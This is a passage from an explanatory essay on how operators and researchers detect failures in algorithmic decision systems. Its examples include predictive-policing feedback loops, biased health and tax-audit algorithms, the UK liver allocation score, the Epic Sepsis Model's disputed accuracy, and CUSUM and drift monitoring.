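But the model also burdens innocent people. It sent investigators to 700 correctly paid claimants, and it would keep doing so every year if nobody discovered that it was barely better than random selection. The random check covers half a percent of claimants, and the agency can usually make it gentler than a fraud investigation by reviewing files it already holds, continuing to pay in the meantime and telling people that it chose them at random. Under those conditions the case for auditing is strong, but it is much weaker if the agency treats randomly selected claimants the same way as suspected ones or does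 not intend to withdraw a model that fails.

When a lender approves loans at random, applicants welcome the approval and the lender bears most of the cost, though borrowers who cannot repay suffer too. IBM Research (2021) presented a method for lenders and others in this position that weighs the harm from such exploratory decisions against the value of the information they provide. Releasing defendants at random would put third parties at risk, which is a good reason to study bail through differences between judges instead.

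### When decisions create the next model's data

Many operators regularly retrain their models on recent records. With selective labels, those records come from cases the previous model selected, so an error in one version can affect the training data for the next. Retraining can make this feedback loop worse, although people often treat it as a fix for outdated models.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the correct one as its settings allow. Put in terms of lending, the proof uses a pool of applicants who would all repay. Of these, 90 percent have one trait and 10 percent have another, and the first model happens to favour the 10 percent. The lender accepts only that smaller group, they all repay, and retraining makes the model as confident as it can be that the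 trait matters. The lender's default rate is zero, and the other 90 percent never get the loans that would produce the data to correct the mistake.

Their remedy is to keep the refused applicants in the calculation and assume the worst about them within a plausible range of repayment rates. In simulated lending, the results came close to those obtained with complete information. How well the method works depends on how narrow a range the lender can justify.

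Predictive policing is the best-known example of a feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of red and black balls, where each colour represents a neighbourhood. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of that colour. If a visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11 percent chance in the other, nearly every patrol eventually goes to the second. If the two rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting number of balls, so the department never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike.

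The researchers also ran the urn with estimates from Oakland, California. Of two areas, the one with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent it all of them. Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present, but they do not remove it. The researchers propose discarding records of crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often police visit each area. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the department drops 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. With this change, the simulated patrols moved to the correct split. The correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, which the researchers admit is doubtful.

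That work built on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who fed Oakland's drug-crime records into the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial policing product. They found that it would keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods, although their estimates of drug use, based on health surveys, showed a different pattern. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions from any real deployment, and the company told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it does not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The two studies therefore show that the loop can happen and how it works, but not how strongly it operated in any city. A police department caught in such a loop would have trouble noticing, because it would send officers where the model predicted crime and they would find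 crime there.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes do become known, but slowly. A borrower may take years to default, and a prediction that someone will reoffend within two years cannot be shown to be wrong until the two years are over. This delay sets a minimum detection lag for anyone who relies on labels, which is one reason for the interest in label-free estimation.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans a month, and a new model raises the share that will eventually default from 5 to 8 percent. If a tenth of defaults happen within six months, about 8 of the first month's loans will have defaulted by then instead of 5, a difference that could easily be chance. If half happen within 18 months, 40 will have defaulted by that point instead of 25, which is hard to attribute to chance. By then the lender has made 18,000 loans with the faulty model, and about 540 more of them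 will default than if it had kept the old model. Combining several months of loans would reveal the problem sooner, but the lender would still have to wait for defaults to accumulate.

Delay can also make the worse model look better. After six months, 0.8 percent of the new model's first loans have defaulted, compared with 5 percent of the old model's completed loans. Counting every loan not yet in default as a success would make the new model look like a sixfold improvement. The lender avoids this mistake by comparing loans of the same age. At six months, the default rate is 0.8 percent for the new model and 0.5 percent for the old one.

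## Harms that show only in statistics

Even when an operator records every outcome, the people its system harms may have no evidence of the harm. If a website shows a job advertisement mostly to men, a woman who would have applied sees other advertisements, and nothing seems wrong. An applicant whom software ranks 400th gets the same rejection as one whose application a recruiter read. A patient whom a hospital's software passes over for a care programme may not know that the programme exists. In these missed-opportunity harms, the system withholds something good, so the person has no bill, arrest or injury to complain about.

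To prove the harm, the woman would need to show what would have happened if the system had treated her differently, which nobody can observe for a single person. The usual substitute is to compare her treatment with that of similar men, but the operator holds those records.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an employer's software passes 10 percent of men's applications to a recruiter, but only 8 percent of those from equally qualified women. A woman whom it rejects has learned almost nothing about the software, because her rejection was 92 percent likely with the bias and 90 percent likely without it. The number of people needed in each group to tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart is roughly

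*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ limits false alarms. Its usual value, 1.96, gives a significance level of 5 percent, meaning the test detects a gap 5 percent of the time when none exists. *z*₂ limits missed gaps. Setting it to 0.84 gives a power of 80 percent, meaning the test detects a real gap of this size 80 percent of the time. The square of 1.96 + 0.84 is 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636, and the squared gap is 0.0004. The sample size for each group is therefore 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 men and 3,200 women.

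| Success rates | People needed in each group | Time needed with 100 applicants a month from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 4 months |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 32 months |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 | 11 years |

Halving the gap between groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a small employer could take years to find a modest bias even if it checked every month. A company that supplies the same software to a thousand employers could pool their records and find the bias within days.

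*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule, a common rule of thumb under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The rule would not flag acceptance rates of 8 percent for one group and 10 percent for another, because 8 is exactly 80 percent of 10.

### Systems that pass the operator's own checks

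Pooling data doesn't help an operator that measures the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

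The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated predicted cost as a measure of need. Sicker people cost more on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. To explain the gap, the researchers point to barriers such as transport and inflexible work, and to mistrust and discrimination within the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the algorithm did not use race.

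Checking the predictions against actual costs would have shown almost no sign of a problem. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients' health instead. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

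Doctors corrected little of this, although the hospital asked them to consider lower-scoring patients for the programme too. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing that healthier patients of another race got the same score.

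Researchers studying commercial algorithms usually have to work from the outside, but this discovery depended on access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was predicting and data on the patients' later health. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The study appeared in October 2019, about six years after the earliest records.

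The manufacturer had enough data to find the gap itself. When the researchers contacted it after finishing their analysis, it repeated the work on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, in a test on existing data. At publication, they still hoped to put the improvements into a future version.

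The British score for allocating donated livers had a similar mismatch between its purpose and what it measured. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the allocation scheme, introduced the score on 20 March 2018, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). The score estimates how long each patient would live with the available liver and how long without a transplant, and ranks patients by the difference. But it counts only the first five years. As Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, this makes expected survival after a transplant about 4.5 years for most groups, so the ranking depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without one.

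Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a liver transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without one and 15 years with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 32.5 more years and the older patient 14. If both are scored as living 4.5 years after the operation, their calculated benefits are 2 and 3.5 years, and the older patient gets the liver.

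A patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, before the system had harmed anyone. The scheme's overall results then gave little reason to revisit the warning. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. Later results are less clear. Under the new scheme, between 6 and 12 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10 to 11 percent before. These figures combine all ages, so they cannot show whether younger patients lost out.

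Waiting times do differ by age. Before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old on the list, found out about the score by accident, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She learned how it treated younger patients from an online calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team. A calculator like this lets a patient change one entry, such as her age, and see what score she would have had, a comparison most people in her position can't make. The Financial Times published her story in November 2023, more than five years after the scheme began.

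The score also predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. For the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The score used separate formulas for the two groups, and Narayanan and colleagues note that the fault was not obvious from either formula and could be found only by simulating patients. The operator revised the score in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit. By contrast, an untested software change in September 2019 altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver, and the operator removed the change after eight days.

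The operator's chief nurse defended the scheme's purpose, telling the BBC that it had to prevent deaths on the waiting list. The president of the British Transplantation Society said that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another. In April 2025, seven patient organizations asked for a review of the age weighting and for more weight on years gained beyond the limit, in a joint response published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The review committee has since finished its work, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that implementation would follow.

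### Getting hold of the comparison

Americans cannot compare their tax audits with other people's, because tax returns are private and the Internal Revenue Service keeps its selection methods confidential. In January 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford research group, which gained access to more than 148 million anonymized returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023).

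Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency did not know anyone's race. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* gives the difference as 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Together these figures imply that the IRS audited fewer than 2 percent of Black taxpayers, so even a Black taxpayer with many Black friends might know nobody else who had been audited.

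Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims but faced 43 percent of the audits of those claims, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Elzayn and colleagues trace the gap among claimants largely to a policy of pursuing overclaimed refundable credits ahead of other kinds of underpayment. The government pays refundable credits even to people who owe no tax. The findings became public in January 2023, about eight years after the tax year they describe. The Treasury, which includes the IRS, had helped produce them. Lawmakers then pressed the IRS to spend some of its new funding on a remedy, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*.

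Outsiders can sometimes create a comparison themselves. Anyone can buy advertisements on Facebook and see summary figures on who received them. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that Facebook's delivery system could favour some groups even when the advertiser chose a very broad audience. The advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content both affected the skew, which came partly from competition between advertisers for users' attention and partly from Facebook's predictions about which groups would find an advertisement relevant.

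A skewed audience could still reflect differences in who is qualified for a job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for this by running pairs of ads for similar jobs at companies with different proportions of men and women. If qualifications explained the skew, both ads in a pair should have reached a similar mix of people. They did not on Facebook, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

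These experiments cannot show when the skew began, because they cover only the days when the researchers' advertisements ran. Facebook had the full delivery records. In March 2019, shortly before the first study appeared, it announced more protection against discrimination in housing, employment and credit advertising. Restricting the audiences advertisers could choose would not have been enough to eliminate the skew, since it also appeared with broad audiences.

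Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used screening software from Workday, an American company. He began to suspect a machine when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He described this as "smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire". The hour of the email was good evidence of automation, but he had only his own rejections to go on, and those alone were little evidence of discrimination by race, age or disability. If every application had a 2 percent chance of success, about 13 percent of people would get 100 rejections in a row without any discrimination.

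Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and four other applicants later joined him. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that the software unfairly disadvantaged some groups whether or not anyone intended it. On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to end the case, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She let claims under California's employment law and federal disability law continue but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

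The June decision was not a ruling on the merits, as lawyers point out in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, so it left open whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said employers control their own hiring, the tools consider only job qualifications, and the company tests them for harm to protected groups. If those tests compare outcomes across groups, Workday has the kind of evidence that Mobley lacks, and the lawsuit may reveal it.

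### What a gap proves

A difference between groups does not prove that a system treated anyone wrongly, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision. Kusner and Loftus note that equal arrest rates for men and women would make little sense for violent crime, because men commit more of it. In the liver scheme, older patients may get priority because they would die sooner without a transplant. Someone who thinks preventing deaths on the waiting list comes first could accept longer waits for younger patients, though the five-year limit would still give a wrong measure of how much those patients gain.

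The objection is stronger against raw gaps than against studies that compare people who are alike in the relevant respect. Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness among patients with the same score, and the second advertising study compared similar jobs. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether catching more unpaid tax required the racial gap. They calculated that if the IRS audited the same number of people who claimed the credit but selected them by total underreported tax, it would audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers and detect more underpayment, although each audit would cost more.

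Gaps between groups can also arise by chance. An operator that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if every group fares equally well. In very large datasets, by contrast, almost any real gap is statistically significant. With a million people in each group and success rates near 10 percent, a test would usually detect a gap of 0.12 percentage points, which may be too small to matter. A gap is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate how the system produced it. Justifying an investigation takes less evidence than a court would need to find discrimination.

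### Data that operators may not collect

An operator can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to each. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for ordinary consumer loans about their race, although the law requires them to collect this information for mortgages. These limits protect people from misuse of the data. For example, a person whom a welfare agency scores for fraud risk has good reason not to want the agency to record her ethnicity too.

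But a system can treat groups differently even when its data leaves out the trait that defines them. The health algorithm did so with race excluded, and the IRS did so without ever having data on race. Workday's statement that its tools ignore protected traits could be true without refuting Mobley's claim, because information such as gaps in employment can stand in for disability.

Researchers can work around missing data by estimating group membership, often from names and addresses. Using such estimates, Elzayn and colleagues could narrow the racial gap in audit rates only to a range of 2.9 to 4.7 times. Errors in the estimates also make real gaps look smaller. Suppose the employer in the earlier example has to guess each applicant's sex and gets 20 percent of each guessed group wrong. Success rates of 10 and 8 percent would then appear as 9.6 and 8.4 percent, and the number of people needed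 in each group would rise from about 3,200 to 8,900. With 100 applicants a month from each group, finding the bias would take more than seven years instead of 32 months.

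## Hospital prediction models that performed worse than reported

American hospitals had been using the Epic Sepsis Model for three or four years before researchers at one of them reported that it missed most cases of sepsis, the severe response to infection that it is meant to predict. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives, so a warning even a few hours ahead would be valuable. Reporting the problem took this long even though hospitals usually learn which patients had sepsis, whether or not the software predicted it. Lenders lack this kind of outcome data for the applicants they refuse.

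Epic Systems, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records, built the model into its software. Every 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. By 2021, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the model, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The model did not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

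### The Michigan validation

In June 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. The team said nobody had published an independent validation before, although Epic replied that two studies of the model's performance had already appeared. The test covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent.

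The main result was an area under the curve of 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

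At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. These counts come from NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the government heart and lung institute that supported the research. The model also flagged 18 percent of hospitalized patients, nearly 7,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch, but only 12 percent of those flagged had sepsis. Even if staff looked only at each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

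Epic disputed the findings. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag as many potential cases as possible. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 67 percent it missed in the study. The area under the curve would have stayed the same, because it does not depend on the threshold.

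The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same share, 7 percent of all sepsis cases, as evidence of how little the model added. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of those 183. This could still be worthwhile if a nurse could rule out sepsis in a minute and kept paying attention after 30 alerts.

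### The dispute over when sepsis begins

Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Billing practices vary, and like the health-cost algorithm, Epic's model predicted a convenient substitute for what hospitals wanted to know. Because it was built to predict when clinicians recognize sepsis, it was poorly suited to finding the cases they overlook.

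Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. Its point about definitions was also fair, since experts still disagree about how to define sepsis. But in 2022 it released a second version that uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. A spokesperson said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model. But the definition appeared in 2016, before hospitals began using that model.

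Epic started work on the second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. The company may already have recognized the weakness, or the new version may have been a routine upgrade, as the company described it. The date Epic noticed the weakness is therefore unknown.

### Why hospitals did not notice

Clinicians were treating most of these patients anyway. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined a larger set of Michigan records and found that 94 percent of stays with sepsis included an order for a relevant treatment or test. In 85 percent, the first such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. So when the model failed to raise an alert, the patient often still got antibiotics, and nobody had a reason to ask about the missing alert. If treatment came late, staff could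 attribute the delay to the disease, which is notoriously hard to recognize. The record contained no entry for a missing alert, so to find missed cases, someone had to list all the sepsis patients and compare the list with the model's scores.

False alarms are more noticeable, because staff have to deal with them. In April 2020, Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). This warning came fourteen months before the validation, but it did not clearly show that the model was at fault. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, so the model may have been scoring patients unlike those in its original data. Even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff.

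Michigan had about 100 sepsis cases every two weeks, which was enough to test the model. With 100 cases and many more patients without sepsis, the margin of error on an area under the curve of 0.63 is about 0.06 either way, which rules out 0.76. Choosing a definition of sepsis and deciding which of the model's predictions should count were harder than collecting enough cases.

### Predictions made after doctors had acted

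An evaluation can count an alert as a success even though it came too late to help. For example, a doctor may suspect sepsis at 9:00 and order antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so the order pushes its score past the alert threshold at 9:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 9:55. An evaluation that compares the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met records a correct prediction 35 minutes ahead, but the doctor learned nothing from the alert. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs already contain hints of the answer.

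Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020. They evaluated the same model three times, each time excluding more of the later scores. They looked for four signs of treatment: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
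|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that used the first method would have concluded that the model was even better than Epic claimed. With the third method, 5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9 percent among all patients in the study. Alerts that came before clinicians had acted therefore did almost nothing to help them identify patients with sepsis.

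Part of the decline occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, the researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but nothing that clinicians had ordered. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that more than half of the decline in Epic's model came from having less data, and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' decisions. The study covered only one medical centre, and an order for a test is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

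### Differences between hospitals

Epic developed the first model with data from three health care organizations. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities later tested it on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at another.

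Some evidence favours the original model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of a sepsis-related death in hospital fell by 44 percent once alerts began. They warn that the study used billing codes to identify patients, and that staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. That would lower the death rate among sepsis patients even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

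The second version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Depending on the system, the area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first. For predictions made before clinicians had acted, the second version still reached 0.80 to 0.90.

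The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases. Even with the right local threshold, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

The choice of what to count also affects the new version's results. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Using one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or in the whole stay if there was no sepsis, gave an area under the curve of 0.86. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 0.62. The first method ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay, although staff would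 have had to respond to them. Counting hour by hour raised the number of false alerts for each correct one from 6 to 24. Epic had not adjusted this copy of the model to local patients. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, all of which had made that adjustment, counting individual predictions over a 12-hour window gave an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.85.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

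Selective labels leave some outcomes unrecorded. Hospitals usually do record the outcome, but the prediction may already have changed it, which can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 patients on a ward will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes. The model flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would not have developed it, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 60 of the 80. The records then show 40 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 20. It appears to catch 50 percent of cases instead of 80, and the share of correct alerts appears to be 10 percent instead of 40. An analyst who didn't know about the early treatment might withdraw a model that had helped 60 people. Retraining on these records could also make the model worse, because the warning signs in those 60 patients would look harmless.

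A harmful model can look accurate if its predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning that people act on them in a way that makes them come true. For example, a model might predict which patients with severe brain injuries will die, and doctors might stop intensive treatment for the 100 with the worst scores. If 40 of them would have survived with treatment, the model was wrong about those 40. But all 100 die once treatment stops, so every prediction looks correct. Checking the predictions against death records would only make the hospital trust the model more.

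Sepsis models can have a milder form of this problem. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help turn a doubtful case into a recorded one, which counts in the model's favour. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. It is somewhat reassuring that they found no significant change in sepsis rates when the new version replaced the old one. But all four health systems were already using alerts from the old version, so the comparison cannot show how alerts themselves affect the number of recorded cases. Their definition also excludes patients with sepsis who were never treated, so cases that both staff and the model missed do not count against the model.

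A hospital can keep alerts from influencing the results by running the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, did this with the second version in 2024 before considering whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues analyzed 198,494 encounters from that trial and found an area under the curve between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics changed the results little. But under Sepsis-3, one of the three definitions, excluding predictions made after the first order for a lactate test lowered the area under the curve from 0.89 to 0.75.

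Silent testing is harder once staff rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. A silent test also measures only accuracy. To find out whether alerts save lives, a hospital could turn them on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths in the other wards.

### Who checks the models

In 2021 the United States had no formal system for monitoring the model's safety or performance across hospitals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. When faulty AI led to poor care, nobody had to report it to a central body. Mandatory reporting would probably have caught few of the missed cases, because someone would first have had to connect a late diagnosis with an alert that never appeared. Drift-detection software looks for changes over time, so it could easily have failed to flag a model that was weak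 from the start.

Checking therefore fell to the hospitals, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that more than 2,300 hospitals could see its models and supporting documentation, but a hospital could not tell from those documents how a model would perform on its own patients.

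In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan results were published, over 100 health care organizations were still using the original model and 95 were using the second version, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. Some may have found that the original performs well locally, since its area under the curve reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems. But that figure includes predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, so it is not enough to show that the alerts help.

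## Statistical monitoring when correct answers are missing

An organization that regularly learns the true outcomes can use software to track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it increases. Many organizations learn the outcomes late or never, so researchers have developed ways to estimate accuracy from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Some of these estimates come very close to the true accuracy in tests. But each method works only if some part of the world has stayed the same, and no one can tell from the data whether it has.

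### Charting errors when labels arrive

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small signs of trouble that would look harmless one at a time. Each week the operator counts the errors *x*ₜ in a fixed number of checked decisions and updates a running score:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The allowance *k* is usually about halfway between the normal number of errors and the number the operator wants to catch. Good weeks lower the score, but never below zero, so years of good performance cannot hide a later fault. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

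For example, a company might use software to read handwritten amounts on invoices. Staff check 50 invoices a week and normally find one mistake, an error rate of 2 percent. The company wants to catch a rise to three mistakes, or 6 percent, so it sets *k* to 2. In the table, a fault begins in week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
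| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes in week 6. Raising the threshold to 5 delays it to week 8 but prevents most false alarms. The averages below follow from the binomial distribution, for a chart that starts at zero.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay if errors rise to 6% | Delay if errors rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 weeks (about 3 years) | 3.4 weeks | 27 weeks |
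| 5 | 2,300 weeks (about 44 years) | 5.4 weeks | 105 weeks |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection of the larger fault by about a week and makes false alarms nearly four times rarer. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm in any week with five or more errors, would take 5.6 weeks to detect the larger fault and give a false alarm every 312 weeks. The CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5 is slightly faster and gives far fewer false alarms.

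With three years between false alarms on each chart, a company running 200 such charts would get more than one false alarm a week, and its staff might stop investigating them. The chart is also slow to catch small losses in accuracy, as the last column shows. At an error rate of 3 percent, the average week has 1.5 errors, which is still below the allowance, so the score tends to fall even though the system has got worse. A lower allowance would catch small losses sooner but cause more false alarms.

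Any wait for labels, such as a lender's 18 months, comes on top of the chart's own delay.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Without labels, operators usually look for drift instead, which is a change in the incoming data or in the model's predictions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of drift as stand-ins for accuracy. The operator compares a batch of current data with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. A statistical test then calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if both came from the same population. The result is a probability or a measure of distance rather than an error rate.

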